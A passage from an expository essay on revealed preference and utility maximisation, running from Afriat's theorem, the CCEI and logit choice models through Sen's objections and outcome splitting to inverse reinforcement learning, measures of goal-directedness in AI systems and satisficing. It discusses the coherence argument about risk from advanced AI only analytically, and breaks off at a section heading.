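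It is obvious that a shopper who maximises utility and always wants more will pass. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that the reverse is also true. By his theorem, a finite set of purchases passes GARP if and only if there is a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function that ranks each basket she bought at least as high as everything else she could have afforded at the time. (Concave means, roughly, that extra helpings add less and less.) Dziewulski and colleagues prove the theorem by constructing such a function. For the second shopper, the construction comes out as

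U = the smaller of (biscuits + 2 × apples) and (2 × biscuits + apples).

The two expressions are the costs of a basket on the two trips, so its utility is the lower of the two costs. Any basket she could afford on the first trip cost at most 10 at that day's prices, so its utility is at most 10. The basket she bought has a utility of exactly 10, so nothing else she could afford has a higher utility. The same reasoning works for the second trip. With more trips, the costs may first need rescaling and shifting, and suitable numbers for this exist exactly when her choices satisfy GARP.

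The theorem doesn't identify a unique utility function, since many would fit two purchases equally well. It also doesn't show how the shopper decides. Someone who always spends half her money on biscuits and half on apples buys exactly what she would buy if she were maximising the number of biscuits multiplied by the number of apples. The as-if claim is true of her even if she splits her money out of habit or because halving is easy.

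### Scoring a near miss

The first shopper's contradiction would be less serious if the baskets she passed up had cost 9.99 instead of 8. Afriat's Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI) measures how serious such a contradiction is. To calculate it, we multiply every budget by the same fraction e and count a basket as affordable only if it fits the reduced budget. The CCEI is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. When e is 0.9, the shopper's budget of 10 becomes 9. The basket she passed up each time cost 8, so she could still afford it with money left over, and her two purchases still conflict. When e is 0.8, the budget is 8 and nothing is left over, so neither purchase reveals a strict preference. Her CCEI is therefore 0.8. A shopper who passes GARP scores 1. People in experiments rarely score 1, though most come fairly close.

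Economists usually read the score as a measure of waste. For example, *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), which uses the index to test expected utility theory, takes 1 minus the score as the largest share of any budget that a person wastes by choosing inconsistently. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, questions this reading. One reason for caution is that the CCEI depends on whichever utility function makes the shopper look best. A score of 0.8 means that by *some* utility function she wasted no more than a fifth of either budget, but her real tastes might be different. If she cares only about apples, she wasted 8 out of 10 on the second trip, because the 2 apples she took home cost only 2.

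*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends the index and argues that it is straightforward to interpret. On its account, the index describes a shopper who aims for a certain level of utility and spends more than she needs to reach it. That is a coherent thing to measure, but it is not the amount she lost by her own standards.

The index also gives one number for the whole set of purchases, so it doesn't show how many pairs of trips conflict, or which ones. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality*, which proposes such tests for AI systems, that the index can miss a contradiction completely. If a shopper buys one of two baskets when they cost the same, and on another trip buys the other when the first is cheaper, she violates GARP. But cutting the budgets even slightly removes the first comparison, so her CCEI is 1.

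Andrews describes an alternative measure, which is how much money a trader could make from the inconsistency. A trader who bought each basket for 8 on the trip when the shopper passed it up, and sold it to her for 10 on the trip when she bought it, would make 4 on sales of 20. This measure is above zero exactly when GARP fails, but it can jump when purchases change only slightly.

A high score may also just mean that the test was easy. If a shopper's budget doubles between two trips and prices stay the same, she can buy anything without contradicting herself, as long as she spends all her money. A perfect score of 1 doesn't mean that her choices are good for her, since someone who consistently buys too many biscuits and regrets it gets the same score.

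### Maximisers who make mistakes

GARP does not allow for chance, but people sometimes pick up the wrong packet. Random utility models allow for this by assuming that people are more likely, but not certain, to choose the option with the higher utility.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed an early version in 1927. In his model, how good an option seems varies from moment to moment, following a bell curve around a stable average, and the person takes whichever option seems better at the time. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described a simpler rule for choices between two options. Each option has a strength, and the chance of choosing A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If cake has a strength of 3 and a biscuit a strength of 1, someone will choose the cake 75% of the time.

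The economist Daniel McFadden developed the version that economists use most, the logit model, in the 1970s. The probability of choosing option A from a list is

P(A) = e^(λu(A)) / [e^(λu(A)) + e^(λu(B)) + …],

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, u is utility and the sum runs over every option on the list. The number λ controls how closely choices follow utility. When λ is 0, every option is equally likely, and when it is very large, the agent almost always takes the best one. With only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry rule with strengths of e^(λu). McFadden derived the formula from a maximiser. Each option's utility has a fixed part and a random part, the random parts are independent draws from a particular distribution, and the agent takes the option with the highest total.

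Ruth's trip to buy biscuits was worth 8.4 to her and staying at home was worth 4. If λ is 1, she goes with probability e^8.4 / (e^8.4 + e^4), which is about 98.8%. When the shop was only 10% likely to be open, going was worth 3.6 and staying was still worth 4, so the formula gives a 40% chance that she goes anyway. The model therefore predicts frequent errors when the options are nearly equal in value, and fewer as the difference grows.

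The random part can represent Ruth's mistakes or things the researcher can't see, such as the rain outside or an unexpected guest. If it represents only things the researcher can't see, Ruth may be choosing perfectly every time. The formula is the same either way, so researchers can predict her choices without knowing which reading is right, but they can't tell from the formula alone whether she makes mistakes.

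McFadden's team tested the model in the 1970s by forecasting what share of commuters in the San Francisco area would use BART, a new rail system. They predicted 6.3%, based on the choices people were making before it opened. The official forecast was 15%, and the actual figure was 6.2%. McFadden said in his Nobel lecture that they had been lucky to get so close.

The logit formula goes wrong when some options are near-copies. Suppose Ruth is equally likely to choose a biscuit or an apple, and the shop starts to stock a second brand of biscuit that she can't tell from the first. The formula now gives each option a probability of a third, so her chance of taking an apple falls from a half to a third, although nothing has made apples less attractive. More flexible models fix this by letting similar options share some of the random part of their utility. But they keep the testable prediction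 that adding an option to a list never makes anyone more likely to choose something already on it.

### Which errors cancel out

Errors matter less to an economist who wants to predict sales than to one who wants to predict what Ruth will do this afternoon. Imagine 1,000 shoppers who each value a packet of biscuits at 2. Buying one at price p has a utility of 2 − p, not buying has a utility of 0, and λ is 1. The logit formula predicts the following sales:

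| Price | Chance that a given shopper buys | Expected sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 731 |
| 2 | 50% | 500 |
| 3 | 27% | 269 |

At a price of 2, each shopper is about as likely to buy biscuits as not, yet total sales will rarely differ from the expected number by more than about 30. When errors are independent, the people in a large crowd who buy biscuits they don't want roughly balance those who forget to buy biscuits they do want.

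It is less clear that successful predictions of this kind support the as-if claim. Gary Becker showed in 1962 that demand would fall as prices rose even if shoppers chose at random. If shoppers with 10 to spend divide it randomly between biscuits and apples, they will spend an average of 5 on biscuits. That buys 5 packets at a price of 1 but only 2.5 at a price of 2, so they buy less simply because their money doesn't go as far. Becker thought this was good news for economics, because its main conclusion about prices doesn't depend on people being rational. For the same reason, though, falling demand is poor evidence that people are rational. Choices that satisfy GARP over many overlapping budgets are better evidence, because random choices would usually violate it.

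The averaging argument fails when everyone errs in the same direction. Suppose the price on the tag is 1 and the till adds a tax of 1, which all the shoppers forget. They pay 2, so the model predicts 500 sales, but the shop makes 731. With a million shoppers, the percentage error would be the same. In 2009 Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft reported a similar effect in an American grocery store, where sales tax is normally added at the till. When they put up tags that showed the price with tax, demand fell by about 8%, although the total price had not changed.

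Failures of willpower also tend to cause errors in one direction. Dieters who slip, for example, usually eat too much rather than too little. Thaler (2016) observes that the standard assumptions imply infinite willpower, since agents choose what is best and "not what is momentarily tempting".

A shared error doesn't always spoil predictions, though. If all 1,000 shoppers overrate biscuits by 1, an economist who studies their purchases will conclude that a packet is worth 3 to them and correctly predict sales at every price. The economist will be wrong only about how much they benefit from biscuits. The forgotten tax is worse for prediction because shoppers respond to it differently from a change in the marked price, so an economist who has learned from price changes will misjudge the tax's effect.

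### Can economics do without the mind?

Friedman thought that economists needn't worry about whether people really calculate. Gul and Pesendorfer, in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011, first circulated in 2005), go further and argue that facts about the mind or brain can't count for or against an economic theory. Dietrich and List, in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016), attribute three claims to them: that only evidence about choices should test an economic theory, that two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory, and that a theory should be a representation of choices, ideally as the maximisation of something.

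Smith (2015) quotes the argument for the first claim, a dilemma, in *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on*. Suppose a brain scan or a survey leads an economist to propose a new theory. If the theory makes new predictions about what people choose, economists can test it on choices, and the scan or survey no longer matters. If it makes no new predictions, it adds nothing. A critical post on Econlib (2006) grants the argument's sensible core, that findings about one subject can't refute a theory about a completely different one, just as a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers.

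But choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, and the philosopher Daniel Hausman has argued that this makes it impossible to define preferences by choices. Romeo kills himself beside Juliet because he thinks she is dead. He could have waited for her to wake up, so his choice seems to reveal a preference for death over a life with her, when he actually prefers the opposite. The shopper who mistook a banana for wax posed the same problem.

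A defender can reply that choices reveal beliefs too. Savage's theorem derives both beliefs and utilities from a rich enough set of preferences between actions, and offering Romeo a bet on whether Juliet was alive would have revealed what he believed. In experiments with posted prices, beliefs hardly matter anyway, because everyone can see what the options are. Outside such experiments, though, the extra choices needed to identify beliefs often aren't available. Smith gives the example of share prices, which depend on what investors expect and on how much they dislike risk. Price data alone can't show which of the two has changed when prices swing. If surveys of investors' expectations predicted later prices, they would be useful even to someone who cared only about prices.

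Dietrich and List object that the second claim confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, an economist can use only purchases as evidence and still take preferences to be real states of mind. Dietrich and List explain a man's trip to Starbucks by his preference for coffee and his belief that there is none at the office. This explanation implies that he will stay at the office if someone installs a coffee machine there and tells him about it. Gul and Pesendorfer could answer that staying is also a choice, so their method can test the prediction. That's true, but the prediction came from a theory about his mind, and before the machine arrives there are no choices of that kind to learn from.

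Economists don't need to study neurons to model choices this way. Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that brain processes are usually the wrong level of detail for explaining choices. Smith, who rejects both of Gul and Pesendorfer's main arguments, admitted in 2015 that he could hardly think of a case where neuroscience had contributed much to economics.

### Sen's objection

Amartya Sen's 1977 essay "Rational Fools" argues against the assumption that one ranking can describe a person's choices, interests and welfare. Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If you stop someone being tortured because the thought of it makes you ill, you act from sympathy and are better off for it. If the torture doesn't affect how you feel but you step in because you think it is wrong, you act from commitment and may knowingly leave yourself worse off.

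Sen illustrates the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains, the second asks which he would have taken. The first says he would have taken the small one, and the second points out that the first now has it. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoys seeing his friend do well, he has no grounds for complaint. He feels cheated because he would have taken it out of commitment to good manners, while still wanting the large one.

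A utility function needn't measure the agent's own welfare, and can give weight to manners or to other people's suffering. This is a good reply to Sen if the claim is only that people choose as if they maximised utility. A shopper who spends more on fairly traded biscuits out of duty can pass GARP as easily as one who likes the taste. But Sen's point still means that economists can't assume from her purchases that she is better off with whatever she chose.

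Commitment causes more trouble when it makes a choice depend on what else is on offer. In a later paper, Sen describes a guest who politely declines the last apple in a bowl but would have taken that apple if there had been two. No ranking of "apple" and "nothing" fits both choices. A defender of utility maximisation can reply that taking the last apple and taking one of two are different outcomes, and that the guest dislikes only the first. This seems right for the apple. But a defender who is always allowed to split outcomes this way can explain away any inconsistency. The shopper's two baskets, for example, become consistent if biscuits bought on the second trip count as a different thing from biscuits bought on the first.

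## The objection that any behaviour fits some utility function

A defender who can split outcomes at will can describe anything as a utility maximiser. The defender can treat each outcome as a complete history of everything that happens, including what the system itself does, and assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the system does what it in fact does and 0 to all the others. A rock lying still on a hillside then maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to histories in which it lies still and 0 to histories in which it moves.

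The same method works when the environment is unpredictable. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes a utility function that awards a point at each step if the system takes the action it would take given everything that has happened so far. Suppose a robot twitches once a second for three seconds, always left, right, right. It scores 3 whatever happens around it, and a robot that twitched in any other sequence would score less.

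This function is useless for prediction, because we can't write it down until we know what the robot will do. But it is still a utility function, and the robot maximises it. If the as-if claim allows functions like this one, it is true of everything, so we learn nothing about a shopper or an AI system from it.

### Shah's argument about AI

Shah was replying to an argument for expecting advanced AI to be dangerous. An agent that violates the axioms of expected utility exposes itself to avoidable losses. A machine much more intelligent than us would notice and avoid any such loss that we could notice, so it would look to us like an expected utility maximiser. And a powerful maximiser whose utility function is even slightly wrong could cause a catastrophe.

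Shah objects that the last step is really about agents with goals. If we mistakenly give a 1 instead of a 0 to a history in which he stubs his toe, the utility function is slightly wrong, but nothing terrible follows. The worry makes more sense if the mistake is about something general, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality.

He gives three examples of agents that maximise some utility function without seeming to have goals: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a table of randomly generated responses. There is no particular way to exploit any of them, and it is hard to say what exploiting the robot would mean, since it doesn't seem to have preferences.

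Shah thinks these agents could in principle be intelligent. The twitching robot might contain a part that predicts the future very accurately but has no effect on how it twitches. He agrees that nobody would build such a thing, but points out that this is a fact about the people who build AI systems, and the argument was supposed to work for any intelligent system, whoever built it.

He also grants that an agent with an explicit utility function inside it would probably pursue goals. Such a function has to be simple enough to write down, and simple functions tend to produce behaviour that looks goal-directed. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but argues that the pressure to be consistent still pushes agents towards goals.

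### Why the theorems survive

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is consistent with all of this. It assumes a fixed set of outcomes, and how much its axioms rule out depends on what those outcomes are.

Maurice, for example, has to choose between staying at home, Rome and the mountains, one pair at a time. Each of the three choices can go either way, so there are eight possible patterns. Six of them fit a ranking and the other two are loops. If what he turns down is part of the outcome, staying at home instead of going to Rome is different from staying at home instead of climbing. There are then six outcomes, and each comes up in only one choice. A loop needs outcomes that come up in more than one choice, so all eight patterns now fit a ranking.

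Treating whole histories as outcomes is the extreme case, because only one history happens. The axioms still apply to an agent's preferences between lotteries over histories, but its behaviour reveals almost none of those preferences.

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, considers someone who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are states of the world at a single moment, she seems to have paid $150 to end up where she started, but if they are whole histories, she may just like round trips. No theorem requires an agent to care about one kind of outcome rather than the other.

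Ngo finds two problems with defining utility over states of the world. The first is that it leaves out some sensible goals. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment may not show whether she succeeded, since records of earlier readers may be lost or false. Shah suggested to him a similar case of a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest.

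The other problem is that nobody returns to exactly the same state. The traveller comes home slightly older and with new memories. If those differences count, she has not gone round in a loop. We normally ignore them, so if someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we conclude that their preferences are inconsistent. But the person now remembers refusing, and the axioms allow an agent to care a great deal about that memory.

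Ngo concludes that "capable agents will look consistent" is a substantial claim only if we sort outcomes by the features that people find important. He would rather drop formal consistency as a way of predicting behaviour and talk about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgment. (He later added that he was no longer confident in his two definitions of consistency, though he stood by the broad argument.)

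### Could any evidence count against it?

Economists had a similar argument about people. Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, distinguishes the claim that people maximise their payoffs, meaning the money or other explicit rewards on offer, from the claim that they maximise utility. He thinks both sides often confuse the two. He argues that experiments have refuted the first claim and that nothing could refute the second.

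One example is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount. In practice, players rarely behave this way, and their behaviour varies between cultures. A defender of utility maximisation can say that players also care about fairness, honour or custom.

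Hodgson also mentions people who take $10 for certain over a 2% chance of $1,000, even though the gamble is worth $20 on average. Cramer's square-root rule for money already accounts for that choice without adding another motive.

Hodgson thinks a defender of utility maximisation can always explain away even a loop of preferences. If someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, the defender can say that the two Zs were slightly different, because the choices were made at different times or in different circumstances. Someone who orders steak one week and fish the next may have seen a report about mad cow disease in between. Something in the circumstances has always changed, so no set of choices can prove an inconsistency. Hodgson does not conclude that utility maximisation is true by definition, because people might not maximise anything, but he thinks no evidence could establish that they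 don't.

This objection goes too far. No two experiments in any science take place in exactly the same circumstances. A physicist who drops a ball on Monday and again on Tuesday assumes that the day makes no difference. An economist who tests whether purchases satisfy GARP also makes assumptions, namely that the shopper's tastes are stable and that she cares only about what is in the basket. The economist tests these assumptions together with the claim that the shopper maximises utility, and her purchases can refute the combination. A defender who then says that biscuits bought on a Tuesday are a different good has replaced the original claim with a new one. Hodgson himself notes the resemblance to the Duhem–Quine thesis, which holds that scientists generally can't test a single hypothesis in isolation.

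He is more convincing when he says that utility maximisation explains little by itself. If we say that a chicken crossed a road to maximise its utility, we learn nothing about chickens or roads. He observes that the economist Gary Becker's predictions about families, crime and much else all depend on further assumptions about what people want.

### When to split an outcome

Some splits are clearly reasonable. For Sen's polite guest, taking the last apple in the bowl is a different outcome from taking one of two. Sen (1993) argues from such cases, in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms.

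Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, discuss another of Sen's examples. A distant acquaintance invites you in for tea, and you would rather accept than go home. The acquaintance then offers you a choice of tea or cocaine, and you go home. You changed your mind about tea because you learned something about your host from the extra option. Here, the natural split is between having tea in an ordinary house and having tea in a house where people take cocaine.

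Bossert and Suzumura keep "apple" as a single outcome and describe good manners as a list of options that a person may not take from particular menus. The guest then chooses the best of the remaining options. He may not take the last apple, so he takes nothing. When there are two, he may take one, and he does because he likes apples. A single ranking that puts an apple above nothing therefore fits both choices.

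But the same difficulty returns if we may invent the norms after seeing the choices. We can then say that a norm forbade everything except what the person chose, and any behaviour fits. The method rules out some behaviour only if we know the norms from another source, as most of us do with the norm against taking the last apple.

John Broome, who devised the Maurice example, proposed a general rule. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, explains it by comparing Maurice with an investor called Herb. Maurice thinks that staying at home is cowardly if he has turned down the mountains, but not if he has turned down Rome. If we split "home" accordingly, his loop becomes a ranking:

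home instead of Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountains ≻ home instead of mountains.

Herb wants only the highest return on his money. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he has odd feelings about certain pairings. His preferences also become consistent if we treat "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different options. But Herb seems confused, and if this split is acceptable, transitivity doesn't rule out any set of preferences.

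Broome's rule is that two outcomes count as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's two ways of staying at home can count as different outcomes, because it is rational for him to care whether staying is cowardly. Someone who wants only a high return has no good reason to care whether Volkswagen was also on the list when he came to own Fiat, so owning Fiat counts as the same outcome either way.

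Broome's rule does assume part of the answer, because applying it requires first saying which single preferences are rational. This conflicts with the view of decision theorists who follow Hume, who hold that no preference is irrational by itself and that reason can criticise only combinations of preferences. Broome accepts that there is a conflict and takes it as an argument against the Humean view.

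Filipović argues that the rule is also circular in less obvious cases. Suppose Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but knows that if he stayed at home he would watch a documentary about mountains, which would make him feel silly if he had just refused to visit some. Feeling silly is a good enough reason to split "home" into two outcomes if it makes staying at home worse in a way that matters, but to decide that, we already need to know whether Maurice can rationally treat the two outcomes as different. Filipović suggests that we instead stop splitting outcomes and accept that rationality requires transitivity in some areas of life but not in others.

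The circularity is a problem mainly if we want to judge whether Maurice is rational. To predict what he will do, we only need to know which differences he cares about, and we can test that. If he goes climbing to avoid being a coward, he should be happy to stay at home when a storm has closed the mountains.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

If many utility functions fit the same behaviour, it is hard to work out which one an agent has. AI researchers call the attempt inverse reinforcement learning, because it starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. (In this work, "reward function" means the inferred description of what the agent is after, not a signal that someone used to train it.)

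In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which reward functions make a given behaviour optimal. There are usually many, and they always include a function that gives every outcome the same reward, because every action is then equally good. They suggested choosing a function that scores the observed behaviour above the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out the constant function, but it is a rule of thumb, and the agent's real goal may be different.

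More varied evidence can narrow the set of utility functions that fit an agent's behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that if an agent chooses partly at random, in the way the logit formula describes, researchers can recover its reward function by observing it in sufficiently different environments or with two different degrees of patience. But this works only if researchers already know how the agent turns its goals into actions. In *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate say that the relationship between human preferences and behaviour is too complex for any simple model to capture fully.

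Without such a model, even two actions are enough to cause trouble. A friend offers Ruth a biscuit or an apple, and she always takes the biscuit. Here are three explanations:

| How Ruth chooses | Utility of biscuit | Utility of apple | What she takes | What she would rather have |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the option with the highest utility | 1 | 0 | Biscuit | Biscuit |
| Takes the option with the lowest utility | 0 | 1 | Biscuit | Apple |
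| Takes biscuits whatever their utility | 0 | 0 | Biscuit | No preference |

All three explanations predict what Ruth takes, but they have different implications for what someone who wants to help her should bring. The second explanation is absurd, but it isn't more complicated than the first, since it replaces "highest" with "lowest" and swaps two numbers.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this in 2018. They showed that even if we knew everything Ruth would do in every possible situation, a preference for simple explanations would not separate what she wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it. Any explanation has to reproduce all her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. We can turn that description into an explanation by adding a line saying either that she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly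 these things, or that she wants nothing and just does them. Both explanations are about as short as possible, so a realistic account, with tastes, habits and lapses of willpower, is unlikely to be shorter.

To infer what people want from what they do, we need to assume something else about them. If Ruth eats biscuits at midnight and says the next morning that she wishes she hadn't, most of us would blame weak willpower. That is sensible, but it assumes that what she says in the morning is better evidence of what she wants than what she did at midnight.

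### Ruling out the trivial functions

The simplest remedy is to decide in advance what may count as an outcome. Choices can violate GARP because the utility function may depend only on baskets of goods. If we let a robot's utility depend only on whether the lights are on, we can't explain its twitching by saying that it likes to twitch. But as Ngo's examples show, a narrow list of outcomes may leave out something the agent cares about.

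Another remedy is to compare the shortest description of a system in terms of goals with the shortest direct description of what it does. A complete list of a chess program's moves in every position would be impossibly long, but "it tries to win" is short and predicts a great deal about those moves. For a rock, a utility function that gives 1 for lying still is also short, but "it lies still" is shorter and predicts just as much. Armstrong and Mindermann's result that simplicity can't separate goals from mistakes does not undermine this remedy, because the chess program can still be much easier to describe with a goal than without one.

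We can also test a utility function in situations that we didn't use to construct it. We can use Ruth's wish for biscuits with her tea to predict what she will do if she finds a packet in the cupboard. We can't do this with a function that just gives 1 to whatever she has done so far, because we would have to see what she did before we could add it.

To take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance towards something is to predict its behaviour by supposing that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. He thinks we are right to say that something has goals if this is a useful way to predict it. By this test Ruth clearly has goals, but the rock does not, because saying that it wants to lie still adds nothing to what we could predict from its weight and the slope. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, take Dennett to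 mean, roughly, that whether something is a goal-directed agent is never a fact independent of observers.

That is hard to accept for anyone who thinks of goals as mechanisms inside the agent. An enormous table listing what Ruth would do in every situation would be as predictable as she is, but many people would deny that the table wants biscuits. The intentional stance also works best when we can guess what the system wants. We are good at guessing this for people and quite good for mice, but we have much less experience with AI systems.

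### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a short corridor. Cheese is equally likely to be at the left or right end, and the mouse sees where it is and moves one way or the other. The calculation has four steps:

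1. Draw a diagram of what affects what. The position of the cheese affects which way the mouse goes, and both affect whether it gets the cheese.
2. Propose a decision and a goal. Here the decision is which way to go, and the utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. For every level of success the mouse could have, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. "Entropy" is a measure of randomness, and choosing the most random behaviour avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does. In this example, the result is the logit formula, with a different λ for each level of success.
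4. Pick the λ that best predicts what the mouse actually does, and compare its predictions with random guesses.

The comparison uses logarithms of probabilities. If the mouse has n possible moves, its score is

MEG = the average of [ln(predicted probability of the move it made) − ln(1/n)].

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best λ, about 0.69, predicts exactly 80%. The average logarithm is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. For random guesses it is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference is 0.19.

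| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The last row is correct because a mouse that always avoids the cheese is as predictable as one that always finds it. The basic measure therefore doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could put a minus sign on the score of any system that does worse than chance.

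Multiplying all the utilities by the same number or adding a constant doesn't change the score, and it shouldn't, because neither changes the preferences the utilities represent. A system always scores 0 for pursuing something it can't affect. A rock scores 0 for everything because it has only one possible move, which random guessing always predicts correctly.

When we don't know a system's goal, we can score the system against every utility function in some class and take the highest score. But if the class includes functions of the system's own actions, a trivial function gives the maximum score to anything that behaves in a fixed way. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goal-directedness towards things other than actions, such as where the cheese ends up. For the same reason, they say, it wouldn't be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards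 the text it writes.

They also prove that if a system can affect one thing only through another, it scores at least as high for the second as for the first. An agent that pursues an outcome next week must therefore score at least as high for the state of the world tomorrow. Researchers don't have to wait a week to look for goal-directedness, but a high score doesn't show whether a goal is final or intermediate.

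MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated agent crossing a grid of 40 squares, with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew it towards the cliff. When they made the agent choose at random more often, its score fell towards zero, both for the goal they had set and for the best-fitting goal they could find. They then made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four. The score for the goal they had set fell, because more ways of behaving now succeeded, which made success weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and so behaved as if it wanted only those.

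The agent was behaving optimally for the larger target, but the method found a narrower goal that predicted its behaviour better, so the measure needs to be read with caution. Telling the two goals apart would require a different test, such as blocking the nearest squares. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a goal may predict behaviour well only in the conditions they tested, and that a system may score low because nobody measured the goal it was pursuing. They think looking inside the system might solve both problems, but that behavioural measures are more practical for now. Even behavioural measures require a way to run different behaviours in the system's environment, and the calculation may be too slow for large problems.

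Xu and Rivera wanted a measure of goal-directedness that was easier to compute. They compare two ways of producing behaviour. The first picks behaviour at random, and the second picks a reward function at random and finds behaviour that is nearly optimal for it. They define a system as goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely than the first to produce its behaviour. They train a classifier to estimate these probabilities rather than calculating them. In small artificial environments, the systems whose behaviour it rated as goal-directed stayed in place less often and kept more options available.

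Xu and Rivera also tried a related test on Llama 2, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies on maths problems with feedback on every word or word fragment, and others with feedback on just one, reasoning that sparse feedback resembles a distant goal. A classifier using the models' internal activity could distinguish the two groups, even when the copies had trained on a different set of problems. The classifier had learned to identify how a model was trained, but Xu and Rivera did not separately check whether the models with sparse feedback pursued goals any more than the others.

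## The case that human choice is produced by other processes

Many psychologists think people choose by procedures that don't involve giving every option a number and picking the largest. In their view, people's inconsistencies come from those procedures and are not just random mistakes. They therefore reject treating people as maximisers who make random mistakes, as the logit model does with shoppers. MacDermott and colleagues' measure compares a mouse with the same kind of maximiser.

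### Taking the first option that is good enough

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that people have neither the information nor the computing power to find the best option. He thought they instead look at options one at a time and take the first that meets their standard, and he later called this satisficing.

Suppose a shop stocks four kinds of biscuit. Ruth would value oat biscuits at 4, lemon at 5, ginger at 7 and chocolate at 9, but she has to pick up each packet and read its label to find out its value. She takes the first packet worth at least 6.

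| Order on the shelf | Packets she looks at | What she takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oat, ginger, lemon, chocolate | 2 | Ginger |
| Lemon, oat, chocolate, ginger | 3 | Chocolate |
| Chocolate, lemon, ginger, oat | 1 | Chocolate |

The shop has the same biscuits each time, so no ranking of the four, without ties, fits all her choices.

A maximiser would behave in the same way if each look lowered its utility. Suppose Ruth expects the next packet to be worth anything from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely, and each look lowers her utility by 0.8. If the best packet so far is worth 6, the next has a 40% chance of being better, and if it is better, it will be worth 2 more on average. The expected gain from another look is therefore 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, which equals the loss from looking. She should keep looking while her best packet is worth less than 6 and stop once she finds one worth more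 than 6.

We could tell the two apart by making packets easier to inspect. Suppose the shop prints larger labels, so that each look now subtracts only 0.2 from the value the shopper gets. A maximiser should then hold out for a packet worth 8, so on the first shelf she would put the ginger biscuits back and go on to the chocolate ones. A satisficer with a fixed standard would still take the ginger. But Simon expected standards to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find, so the sharper test is whether Ruth changes her standard as soon as she learns about the labels, or only after several quick successes.

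In a 2011 experiment by Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin, each option was a sum of money written as an arithmetic problem, so people had to work out its value. The researchers recorded which option people favoured at each moment. Many people went through the options one by one and stopped at the first amount above some level. That level changed systematically with the list of options, which rules out a fixed standard. This behaviour is consistent with maximising utility while accounting for the effort of searching, but also with satisficing by a standard that people adjust.

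In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues apply the idea of search costs to thinking in general. They favour resource rationality, the assumption that people make sensible use of limited time and computing power. On this view, habits save people the trouble of planning. An AI system that learned from human behaviour could use this assumption to separate what people want from their mistakes, for example by giving more weight to choices they made after long thought.

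This assumption is testable only if researchers can measure the costs independently. If they can choose the costs after seeing the behaviour, they can make any choice look sensible, just as a defender who splits outcomes can. The costly-search explanation also leaves out the effort of working out when to stop. Ruth would have to know how good the biscuits are likely to be and calculate the figure of 6, whereas a satisficer needs only a standard.

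### Choosing without a total score

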